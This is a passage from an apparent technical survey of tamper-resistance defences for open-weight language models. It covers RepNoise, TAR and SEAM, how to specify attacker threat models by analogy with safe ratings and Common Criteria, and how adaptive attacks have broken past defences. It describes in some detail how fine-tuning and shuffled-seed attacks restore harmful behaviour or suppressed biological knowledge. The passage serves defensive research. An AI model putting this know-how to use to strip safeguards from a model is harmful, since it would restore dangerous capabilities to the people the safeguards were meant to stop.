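| Stability under bounded perturbation | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | |
| Removal of harmful information | RepNoise, KT-IPA | |
| Simulated attack | Booster, Antibody, MLAC, TAR, KT-IPA | CTRAP |
| Coupling | | SEAM, SDD |

KT-IPA appears twice because its two stages use different losses. Some methods also combine strategies. SEAM, for example, both raises the harmful loss and sets its trap.

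Zloczower and colleagues argue that each of the four kinds of loss is limited by its finite model of the attacker, which covers only disturbances up to a certain size, the representations that exist during training, an attack of a few steps, or a link that holds near the released weights. After release, nothing enforces the protection, and the attacker can move the weights as far as they like.

### A two-parameter example

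A very small model shows how a safeguard can resist the first steps of an attack and yield later. Suppose that a model's harmful ability depends on two parameters. Let $a$ stand for how strongly the model represents a dangerous subject internally, and $b$ for how strongly its answers draw on that representation. The model gives the harmful answer perfectly when $ab = 1$, and the harmful loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_h(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - ab)^2.$$

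The two parts of the gradient are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_h}{\partial a} = -(1 - ab)\,b, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_h}{\partial b} = -(1 - ab)\,a.$$

During fine-tuning, $a$ changes at a rate proportional to $b$, and $b$ changes at a rate proportional to $a$. If the developer makes both very small, neither changes much at first, and the loss around the released model is almost flat.

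Let an undefended model start at $a = b = 0.5$ and a safeguarded one at $a = b = 0.01$, and let the attacker train both with a learning rate of 0.1. The harmful loss develops as follows:

| Attack steps | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.281 | 0.039 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Safeguarded | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.496 | 0.471 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.002 |

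An evaluator who stopped after 20 steps would find that the attack had lowered the safeguarded model's harmful loss by less than 1%, but by step 60 the safeguard is gone. While the loss looked flat, each step was making both parameters about 10% larger, and this growth compounds until the gradient is large enough to lower the loss noticeably. Starting the parameters at 0.001 instead of 0.01 would delay the fall by only about 24 steps, since $\ln 10 / \ln 1.1 \approx 24$, and another tenfold reduction would add another 24.

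The example shows why a small gradient at the released weights isn't enough by itself, although real models have billions of parameters and not every anchoring method creates a plateau like this. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, reach a related conclusion for bowl-shaped losses. Earlier researchers had tried to slow attackers by raising the condition number, the ratio between the loss's sharpest and gentlest curvature. In the formula they relied on, a high condition number lowers the attacker's guaranteed minimum rate of progress, but it doesn't stop the attacker from going faster. Nguyen and colleagues derive a limit on how fast the attacker can go, which depends on the condition number and the size of the gradients along the attacker's whole path. Their method, BECON, raises the condition number and uses a one-step rehearsal like Booster's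 to flatten the harmful loss near the released weights.

### RepNoise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves a model's harmful representations in place and only bypasses them. Fine-tuning can then recover them quickly. Their method, RepNoise, tries to remove the information in those representations. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a shift from keeping the model's outputs safe to eliminating what an attacker could use inside it.

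The method needs harmful questions, each paired with a harmful answer and a safe one. For their main tests Rosati and colleagues used 10,000 questions from BeaverTails. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, \ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

The term $\ell_{\text{stability}}$ is the prediction loss on the safe answers and keeps the model working normally. The term $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$ is the prediction loss on the harmful answers, which training raises because the term has a minus sign. In practice the program uses the logarithm of this loss, because the loss itself could grow until it outweighed the other terms. The noise term, $\ell_{\text{noise}}$, measures how far the activations on harmful answers are from random numbers drawn from a bell curve. If the activations looked like the same noise whatever the text, they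 would carry no information about the text. The program applies both terms for harmful answers at every layer and leaves out the words that the harmful and safe versions share, so that it doesn't also scramble the question.

The method's resistance to attack depended mostly on the noise term. Without it, the defence training changed mainly the last layers, and attacks with 10,000 examples raised harmfulness to between 0.70 and 0.77. Resistance also depended on changing the earliest layers. When Rosati and colleagues kept those layers fixed while building the defence, a mild attack raised harmfulness to 0.73, compared with 0.08 against the full method.

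Rosati and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights and fine-tunes the model on harmful questions and answers. The defence succeeds if pushing the model's harmfulness past a threshold the defender has chosen takes more training than the attacker can carry out. They also require the defended model to keep its abilities, resist fine-tuning on harmful examples that the defender did not use, and still learn harmless tasks about as well as before.

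RepNoise was tested on Llama-2-7b-chat with attacks that used 1,000 or 10,000 harmful BeaverTails examples at three learning rates. The attacks were this large because 100 examples had barely affected the undefended model on the harmfulness measure used. That differs from the earlier results of Qi, Zeng and colleagues, possibly because the examples were different. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness started at 0.05. After the attacks, it was between 0.47 and 0.74 for the undefended model and between 0.08 and 0.13 with RepNoise. With Vaccine, another defense, it reached at least 0.72 in every attack with 10,000 examples. RepNoise lowered the MMLU score from 46% to 45%, and the model learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did.

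In these main tests, the defender had trained on the same examples that the attacker later used, which Rosati and colleagues call the best case for the defence. They therefore also tested RepNoise with five categories of harm withheld from the defender, and harmfulness after an attack with 1,000 examples from those categories was still no more than 0.14. They claimed that RepNoise was the first defence to mitigate attacks that use data like the defender's own when the defender has no control over the model after release, but they reported that more thorough attacks, or attacks using a different set of harmful questions, could still defeat it.

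### TAR

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates much longer attacks during training than Booster does. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) used it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mainly to suppress expert knowledge of biological, chemical and computer security. The developer supplies the model, a forget set, a retain set and a collection of fine-tuning attacks to simulate.

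The first stage is unlearning. The program assigns a fixed random direction to each word or word fragment and trains the model so that its activations on the forget set line up with those directions, while still predicting the retain set well. This stage alone lowered the model's score on WMDP-Bio from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to chance, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to an average of 61.6%.

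The second stage, called the outer loop, makes the unlearning harder to reverse. It has 750 rounds, and each works like this:

1. The program takes the current weights and fine-tunes them for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At points along the way, it measures a tamper-resistance loss, which is low if the attack is failing.
3. It goes back to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them to lower that loss, and to keep the model's performance on the retain set.

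As a formula, the outer loop looks for weights that minimize

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}} \big[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta)) \big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

$\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks, $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights that one of them produces, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attacks. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is the tamper-resistance loss. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ combines the prediction loss on the retain set with a penalty for changing the model's activations on that set, and the two $\lambda$s balance protection against usefulness. Calculating exactly how a change in $\theta$ would alter the outcome of a whole attack takes too much computation, so the program computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to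 the original ones.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ turned out to be important. An obvious option, which Peter Henderson and colleagues had used in MLAC, is to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacker's loss shot up in the first few simulated steps and then quickly came down. They had more success with entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_w p_w \log p_w,$$

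where $p_w$ is the probability the model gives to $w$ as the next word or word fragment. Entropy is highest when the model considers every continuation equally likely. Training for high entropy after each simulated step kept the attacker's loss high along the whole rehearsal. For refusals they used a different loss, which is low if the attacked model still prefers refusing to complying.

Their attacker can change the weights in any way but has limited computing power. They give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit. They assume that no attacker will use a large fraction of the computing power that went into training the original model, since anyone who could do that could train a model without safeguards. The threat model excludes attacks that use only prompts.

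The first version of the paper, in August 2024, claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the revised version claims hundreds. Qi and colleagues had found that the results at 1,000 steps changed with the order of the attacker's data, and Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a software bug. Because of the bug, their original tests used only data orders that had also occurred during the defence's training. They also found a lot of forget-set material in the retain set, and retrained their models without it. With both problems corrected, resistance was consistent for 500 steps and varied after that.

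The revised tests used 26 attacks on the biology safeguard and 24 on each of the others, and varied the data, the training method and the amount of training. WMDP scores were as follows:

| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attacks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

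Two earlier unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, ended with scores above 60% in biology. In one attack that lasted 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, so the model typically gave the correct next word fragment a probability of less than 1 in 1,000. The simulated attacks had lasted only 64 steps, so the protection held for much longer than they did. Longer simulated attacks kept the loss high for more steps.

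TAR lowered general ability more than RepNoise did. Scores on the unrelated parts of MMLU fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three safeguards. Some attacks that used methods such as LoRA did better than others. Tamirisa and colleagues could repair particular weaknesses by adding the attack that had succeeded to the rehearsals. In one case, this cut the biology score after that kind of attack from 58.7% to 29.7%. The refusal version was less effective. After tampering, prompts designed to defeat refusals worked 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the original model.

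### SEAM

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) observes that in most defended models, the gradient on harmful data still gives an attacker a usable direction for fine-tuning. The paper's method, SEAM, leaves that gradient in place and tries to make the model lose its general capabilities when an attacker follows it.

Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. An attacker who takes a small step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_h$. The effect on the capability loss is approximately

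$$\mathcal{L}_c(\theta - \eta g_h) - \mathcal{L}_c(\theta) \approx -\eta \, g_h \cdot g_c = -\eta \, \lVert g_h \rVert \, \lVert g_c \rVert \cos(g_h, g_c).$$

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. When it is negative, a step that teaches harmful behaviour also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. SEAM therefore includes the cosine in its loss:

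$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SEAM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{up}} + \beta \cos(g_h, g_c).$$

The unlearning term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}$ raises the harmful loss, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$ is the prediction loss on refusals. Unlike the general scheme of Zloczower and colleagues, SEAM has no separate term for capability, because Wang and colleagues found that training on refusals preserved the model's usefulness better. Again, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the terms.

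Lowering the cosine directly would require second derivatives for billions of weights. SEAM instead estimates the second-derivative information it needs by comparing gradients at the current weights with gradients at slightly shifted ones. It uses 4,000 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, GPT-4o's refusals to the same questions, and 4,000 examples from Alpaca to represent ordinary use.

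Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights and can choose the learning rate and other training details. They tested mainly Llama-2-7b and measured general ability as the average score on four multiple-choice tests, which was 50.8% with SEAM and 51.6% without. In their basic test, the attacker used 1,000 harmful examples and increasingly aggressive training. Models with most other defences, including Vaccine, RepNoise and TAR, became much more harmful under the stronger attacks and kept their general ability. The model with SEAM stayed the least harmful, and under the strongest attack its general ability fell below 30%, close to guessing on some of the tests. Without SEAM's cosine term, the attacks left general ability largely intact.

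They counted an attack as successful only if harmfulness exceeded 10% while general ability stayed above 30%. None of the attacks in their main comparison met both conditions, regardless of the amount of data, the learning rate or whether the attacker used full fine-tuning or LoRA. When the attacker hid harmful examples among ordinary ones, so that a fifth of the data was harmful, harmfulness reached 76.6% for the undefended model and 9.5% for SEAM.

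A separate test used categories of harm that were absent from SEAM's training. After the strongest attack, SEAM's harmfulness was 0% and its general ability was 26.6%, compared with 77.5% and 48.9% for the undefended model. After the weakest attack, SEAM's harmfulness was 11.7% and its general ability was 49.7%, just enough for the attack to count as a success by the thresholds in the main comparison.

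Wang and colleagues claimed that SEAM leaves attackers in a "no-win situation", in which weak attacks fail and strong ones destroy the model. They reported that SEAM withstood several attacks adapted to it. But they did not test very large models, and they left for future work the case of attackers who pursue one harmful task while trying to preserve the model's other abilities.

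## Specifying the attacker a safeguard must withstand

RepNoise, TAR and SEAM each reported that their safeguard resisted fine-tuning, but each assumed a different attacker, so the results are hard to compare. Engineers in other fields deal with this problem by rating a product against one stated attacker.

### The TL-15 rating

Any safe will open if someone works on it for long enough, so the industry rates safes by how long they hold out against particular tools and levels of skill. In *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, Blaze (2004) considered the threat models behind these ratings far more sophisticated than those in computer science.

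TL-15 is a common rating for burglary-resistant safes, and Qi and colleagues (2025) cite it as an example of a properly limited claim. The American testing company Underwriters Laboratories (UL) gives two skilled people 15 minutes to break in with a restricted set of tools, such as grinding points and drills up to half an inch wide. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, the clock runs only while they are using a tool, and the safe fails if they open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches. The same company's *UL Rated Safes* says the testers first study the drawings and engineering specifications, then have about 20 minutes to plan.

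The test covers only the door and front face. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) has a separate class, TL-15X6, for safes that pass on the door and the body. The basic rating is enough for a safe set into a wall or floor, where the building protects the other sides. The size of the hole testers must make also matters. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes a related scheme for gun safes in which the two highest levels both involve ten-minute attacks, but at the top level the testers have better tools and need a hole of only two square inches.

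Blaze points out that these ratings aren't true lower bounds, because someone may invent a better tool after the test. They leave some margin, since a burglar rarely works under laboratory conditions. US government containers rated at zero minutes against forced attack can take an hour or more to open in the field. An open-weight model has no such margin, because the attacker can use the same software as the tester and often has more time.

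### Scoring an attack with Common Criteria

Attacks on software and electronics vary more than attacks on safes, so a fixed list of tools works less well. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards and operating systems, lets evaluators consider any method of attack and then scores the effort that each one takes. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the manual for evaluators, calls this effort the attack potential and awards points for five factors:

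| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made types 9 |

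The evaluator adds up the points. A total below 10 is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and 25 or more is Beyond High. A product claimed to withstand attackers of High potential fails if an attack worth 21 points succeeds.

The manual works through the case of a computer network whose users log in with a pass number of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and runs such as 3456 or 7654 are forbidden. In the worst case a user chooses only four digits. There are seven rising and seven falling runs of that length, which leaves

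$$10 \times 9 \times 8 \times 7 - 14 = 5{,}026$$

possible numbers. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour. On average the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours.

That time falls between a day and a week and earns 1 point. The attack needs no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment, and the manual counts access as unlimited because nobody controls the terminals, so the total stays at 1 and the login fails at every level of the standard. Requiring six digits would allow 151,190 possible numbers and lengthen the average attack to about 52 days, but the score would rise only to 7, which is still Basic.

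Under Common Criteria, an attack on an open-weight model scores zero for access, because the attacker has the weights. By Kerckhoffs's principle, the developer should also assume that the attacker knows the design, so the attack scores zero for knowledge too. An attack that takes a proficient engineer a week with specialized hardware scores $1 + 3 + 4 = 8$, which is Basic. An attack would reach the High range if it took an expert with the same hardware more than two months ($10 + 6 + 4 = 20$). These scores are only a rough guide. Common Criteria states that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for each technology.

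A single score can also hide the difference between the effort needed to invent an attack and the effort needed to repeat it. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, has evaluators of devices such as smart meters score the two separately before adding them. Someone repeating the attack has a script to follow, so they may need less time and skill. Repeating an attack on an open-weight model can take almost no effort, since the first attacker can share the altered weights. If a developer reported only the total, a difficult first attack could make the safeguard look strong even after everyone else could download those weights.

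### The parts of a threat model for open weights

A threat model for an open-weight safeguard must specify the attacker's goal, access, knowledge of the defence, permitted changes, data, computing budget and number of tries. It must also specify the capability the attacker has to preserve and the threshold for success.

The attacker's goal determines which measurement to use, such as WMDP for suppressed knowledge or StrongREJECT for refusals. A threshold on that measurement then determines whether the safeguard passes. For RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues (2024) let the defender choose this threshold, $\varphi$, so a lenient choice can make a weak safeguard pass, just as a safe is easier to certify if only a large hole counts as a breach.

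Their definition of a successful attack doesn't require the model to remain capable, and one of their own control experiments shows why it should. They took a model with random weights, which could not produce a sentence, and trained it on the harmful examples. Its harmfulness score reached 0.86, higher than that of the undefended Llama model after any of the same attacks. It had learned to imitate the harmful text in the dataset and had no general ability behind it. A claim of durability should count only attacks that leave a useful model. It then has the form

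$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A},\; C(a) \,\ge\, c} H(a) \le \varphi,$$

where $H(a)$ is the harmfulness or recovered knowledge after attack $a$, $C(a)$ is the model's general capability at that point, and $c$ is the least capability the attacker can accept. The remaining entries define $\mathcal{A}$, the set of attacks the claim covers.

An attacker usually has full access to an open-weight model's weights, but may know only that some safeguard exists, or may also have its code and training data. This knowledge can determine whether the safeguard holds. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduced SpecDef, which rearranges a model's weights so that its answers stay the same but further training becomes very slow. The paper proved that this works against an attacker who trains the model in the ordinary way, but that one who knows enough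 about the defence can restore fast training. Doing so enlarges the model in proportion to the number of changes undone.

The entry for permitted changes should state whether the attacker may only fine-tune the model or may also alter it in other ways, such as by pruning, which deletes some of the weights. The entry for data should state how much the attacker's examples may differ from the developer's. Rosati and colleagues (2024) think defenders are unlikely to have examples that overlap much with those of real attackers. RepNoise training against harmful questions did not protect the model from being trained to produce toxic text.

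Many papers give the attacker's budget as a number of training steps, but the computation per step varies because a step can process a few examples or thousands. Computing time on a named chip is easier to compare, and the developer should also state the labour and skill required. The developer should date the price of that computing time. ENISA notes that attackers' tools keep getting cheaper and more powerful, so its equipment ratings need periodic revision.

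The number of tries deserves its own entry because fine-tuning is partly random. Shuffling the attacker's data, which changed TAR's results, could also decide whether RepNoise held, as Qi and colleagues (2025) found. Suppose each run succeeds independently with probability $p$. The chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If the chance $p$ that a single run succeeds is 1%, five runs give the attacker a 5% chance of at least one success, 40 runs give 33%, and 360 runs give 97%. Real attackers can do better because they can use what they learn from earlier runs to adjust the next one.

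### Four threat models compared

RepNoise, TAR, TamperBench and SpecDef all come with a stated threat model, but their terms differ considerably:

| | Attacker's goal | Changes to the model | Limit on effort | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Harmful answers | Supervised fine-tuning | Training steps the attacker can afford | Pruning, reinforcement learning, tampering without training |
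| TAR | Mainly to restore suppressed knowledge | Any in principle, fine-tuning in the tests | Hundreds of steps in the revised claim | Pruning in the tests, prompt-only attacks, computing near the scale of the original training |
| TamperBench | Compliance with harmful requests, with at most a 10% loss of capability | Nine attacks on weights or internal activations | 40 trials per attack | Pruning, distillation, safeguards that suppress knowledge |
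| SpecDef | Harmful use, such as weapons development | Any change to the weights | Training steps | Distillation, training from scratch |

RepNoise has the narrowest threat model. Its tests were narrower still, since Rosati and colleagues (2024) varied the amount of data and the learning rate but left stronger attacks, including ones adapted to the defence, for future work. TAR's threat model is broader than its tests, which, as Qi and colleagues (2025) observe, do not go beyond fine-tuning. A reader who saw only the threat model could assume that TAR resists pruning, although nobody had measured this.

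TamperBench puts more weight on the attacker's freedom to search. For each model, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials of each of the nine attacks and reported the most harmful result that stayed within their limit on how much capability the model could lose. They also reported the average across malicious attacks to indicate how much searching an attacker might need. But they used the same kinds of attack on every model, so a safeguard that did well could still fail against an attack designed specifically for it. TamperBench can evaluate safeguards that remove knowledge, but this study covered only refusals.

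Rosati and colleagues (2026) make a distinction similar to the one between average-case safety and worst-case security. SpecDef's guarantee applies in what they call the "safety regime", where nobody is trying to break the safeguard, but not against motivated attackers.

### When an exclusion is legitimate

Every threat model leaves something out. Common Criteria allows evaluators to set aside an attack if the product's surroundings prevent it, for instance if only authorized people can reach the device, but they must record the reason. Its vulnerability analysis also excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. This exclusion is reasonable as long as cryptographers examine the algorithms separately and buyers know that the certificate doesn't cover them.

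The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on controlled surroundings to justify excluding an attacker, but cost can justify it. Rosati and colleagues (2026), like Tamirisa and colleagues, exclude attackers who could afford to train a comparable model from scratch. This seems fair, but it would become less so if training costs fell and many more people could afford it.

Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an existing one, is a harder case. Rosati and colleagues (2026) group it with training from scratch, but imitating a finished model can take far fewer resources than creating one. The new model doesn't inherit the weights that the developer made resistant to training, but it may also not learn what the original no longer shows. A developer who excludes distillation should therefore estimate the resources it requires and test whether it restores the suppressed capability.

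If an attack takes fewer resources than those already in the test, its resource demands can't justify leaving it out. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that safeguards built to resist harmful fine-tuning remained brittle against tampering that took fewer resources and involved no training. A developer may still claim that such a safeguard resists fine-tuning, but not that it protects the model from misuse, because an attacker will choose the easiest route. Blaze describes a similar mismatch in safes. Many have walls that take great effort to penetrate but a lock that someone familiar with lock manipulation can open without leaving evidence. The industry therefore rates locks separately, and its best mechanical locks should resist expert manipulation for at least 20 hours.

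Under Common Criteria, an attack beyond the stated attacker's means doesn't cause the product to fail, but the evaluator must also report it as a residual vulnerability. For an open-weight model, this would mean disclosing that such an attack works and roughly what it costs, even if the developer withholds the details.

### Rewriting a vague claim

Consider the sentence "Our model has a durable safeguard against biological misuse." Nobody could refute it, because the developer could answer any successful attack by saying that the safeguard was never meant to withstand it. A testable version might read as follows, with invented figures for a model that scored 70% on WMDP-Bio before the safeguard and 28% afterwards:

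| Part of the threat model | Testable claim |
|---|---|
| Goal | To restore the suppressed biological knowledge |
| Access | A complete copy of the released weights |
| Knowledge of the defence | The published method, its code and the developer's training data |
| Permitted changes | Any change to the weights or internal computation, with or without training, except distillation into a new model |
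| Data | Any publicly available text, including text the developer did not use |
| Budget | Two machine-learning experts for four weeks, with 10,000 hours of computing on a named chip |
| Number of tries | As many as the budget allows, with only the best result counting |
| Capability to preserve | At least 90% of the safeguarded model's MMLU-Pro score |
| Success threshold | A WMDP-Bio score of 40% or more |

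The developer claims that no attack within these terms succeeds. If a critic stays within the budget and produces a model that scores 45% on WMDP-Bio and keeps 95% of its MMLU-Pro score, the claim is false, even if 200 earlier runs failed. A model that reached 45% but lost a third of its general capability would not refute the claim. Neither would an attack that took a year, although the developer would have good reason to disclose it.

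The developer should justify the threshold by explaining why a model that scores 39% would offer an attacker little help, because the multiple-choice score alone cannot establish this. A threshold of 65% would let the developer declare success even after an attack had recovered almost all the lost knowledge, while at 29%, random variation in the test could count as a break.

A developer should claim only the attack budget that its testers have spent. UL does not infer a 60-minute rating from a 15-minute test, and a developer whose testers worked for four weeks has no basis for claiming that a safeguard would withstand a three-month attack. Under Common Criteria's table, an attack that needed the full four weeks would score 4 points for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for specialized equipment. The total of 14 is at the bottom of the Moderate range, so even this fairly demanding claim covers an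 attacker much weaker than the strongest the standard considers.

The claim also needs a model version and a date. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) calls for a new search of public vulnerability databases if at least 30 days pass between the evaluator's search and the final report. A developer of open weights has even more reason to check for new attacks just before release, because it cannot recall the model afterward, even if it withdraws an outdated claim.

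## Attacks designed for a particular defence

Running existing attacks is the easiest way to test a safeguard, but it reveals little about what an attacker could do after studying the safeguard and looking for its weak point, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can. An attack designed with knowledge of a particular defence is called an adaptive attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that the attacker must build it after the defenders have finished, and that only the threat model, which states what an attacker may do, may restrict it. If the defenders then repair a weakness, they need a new adaptive attack on the repaired version.

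### Who moves last

An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose that there are two safeguards and two attacks, and that harmfulness after each attack is as follows:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Safeguard B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A developer who knows that the testers will use attack 1 can choose safeguard A, and one who expects attack 2 can choose B. Either way the test report gives a harmfulness of 0.1. An attacker who sees the safeguard first and then picks the attack gets 0.8 every time. If $H(a, d)$ is the harmfulness after attack $a$ on safeguard $d$, then

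$$\max_a \min_d H(a, d) \;\le\; \min_d \max_a H(a, d).$$

The left side of the inequality is the case where the developer responds to a fixed attack, and the right side is the case where the attacker responds to a safeguard the developer has committed to. The inequality holds for any table of numbers, and in this table the two sides are 0.1 and 0.8. Releasing a model's weights puts the developer in the second case.

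Developers can overestimate a safeguard's robustness without being dishonest if they revise it until it survives the attacks they have and then report its results against those attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues added one kind of attack to those simulated in TAR's training because it had broken earlier versions, and their final tests included longer attacks of the same kind. This is a sensible way to improve a defence, but surviving that attack is then weak evidence that the defence will survive a different one. When an attack fails, the designer can record a success and stop, while someone who wants to break the defence tries to find out why the attack failed and changes it.

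### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Machine-learning researchers learned this from image classifiers, which are models that label pictures. In 2013 they showed that a change too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel an image. They call such an altered image an adversarial example. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the classifier's loss as high as possible:

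$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta, y),$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. The usual attack takes many small gradient steps, as fine-tuning does, except that the steps go uphill and alter the pixels instead of the weights.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods of detecting images altered to fool a classifier and defeated all ten. Five gave no extra protection against an attack designed for them, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One method added a category for altered images to a classifier of handwritten digits. The modified classifier caught 98.5% of the altered images that Carlini and Wagner made without taking the new category into account. When they aimed the same attack at the modified classifier, every attempt succeeded, and the changes to the images were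 on average only about 10% larger.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed that their methods withstood an attacker with full access to the classifier, though none offered a mathematical guarantee. Seven defences relied on an effect that Athalye and colleagues named obfuscated gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partially. They could not push the other two below the accuracy their papers had claimed. Both of those defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and their accuracy under attack was modest, at 47% and 15%.

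Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) then wrote a guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They observed that other researchers soon refuted most papers that proposed defences, and thought this was in large part because security is difficult to evaluate. The guide sets out good practice for designers and reviewers.

The share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). The researchers then got past all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, almost all of which had been tested this way. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general. They aimed only to show that the robustness originally reported was too high,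 but most of the defences turned out to add none.

Many of the original tests failed because designers reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering how to change it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier papers encouraged this by describing only the final, successful attack and not how researchers had found it. Their own attacks used only known techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried, but no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. A fixed set of tests, such as the nine attacks in *TamperBench*, can therefore show that a safeguard is weak more reliably than it can show that one is strong.

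They also found that several designers had combined a new defence with training on adversarial examples and ended up with a classifier weaker than that training alone would have produced. The attack used during training had worked badly against the new defence, so the classifier had trained only on weak adversarial examples. TAR and the other methods that simulate attacks during training run the same risk.

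In 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues reported that language models' defences against malicious prompts also often failed once attackers adapted to them.

### Obfuscated gradients

A gradient attack works only if the gradient points towards a successful adversarial example. Athalye and colleagues found three ways a defence can prevent this. Some defences include an operation such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. Others add randomness, so a gradient computed from one random draw is a poor guide to the rest. In others, a long chain of computations makes the gradient extremely small or extremely large. In all three cases, adversarial examples still exist, and the defence only stops the usual method from finding them.

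Thermometer encoding belongs to the first group. It turns the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, which changes in jumps and so provides no usable gradient for gradient descent. Its designers combined it with training on adversarial examples and reported 80% accuracy under their own attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure, but accuracy fell to 30% when they used a smooth approximation of the jumps to compute the gradient. Training on adversarial examples without the encoding gave about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust.

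In the original paper, adversarial examples made for a different classifier reduced accuracy to 67%, further than the designers' direct attack did. An attacker who can use the defended model's gradient should do at least as well as one who cannot, so the direct attack must have been working badly. Athalye and colleagues list several such warning signs. For instance, random guessing may find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, or an attack may fail even when the attacker can change the image without limit.

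Sometimes designers hadn't tried the attack that later broke their defence. One defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers tested attacks on a few fixed patterns and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues optimized over the whole range of random changes and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

### Re-testing RepNoise and TAR

Carlini later joined Qi and colleagues (2025) in re-testing two weight-level safeguards, RepNoise and TAR, chosen because both had a clear threat model and an explicit condition for failure. They attacked the safeguarded models that the RepNoise and TAR teams had released, stayed within each team's threat model, and consulted both teams to make sure they had reproduced the methods correctly. For TAR, they tested the version that suppresses biological knowledge and mostly used its second release, as the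 TAR team had requested.

Qi and colleagues began by repeating the original attacks. The RepNoise team's program had presented the attacker's examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result, and with that setting they reproduced the published figures. They then ran each attack five times with the examples shuffled, using a different random seed each time to set the order. The published figures lay within the range of the five runs, but at two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

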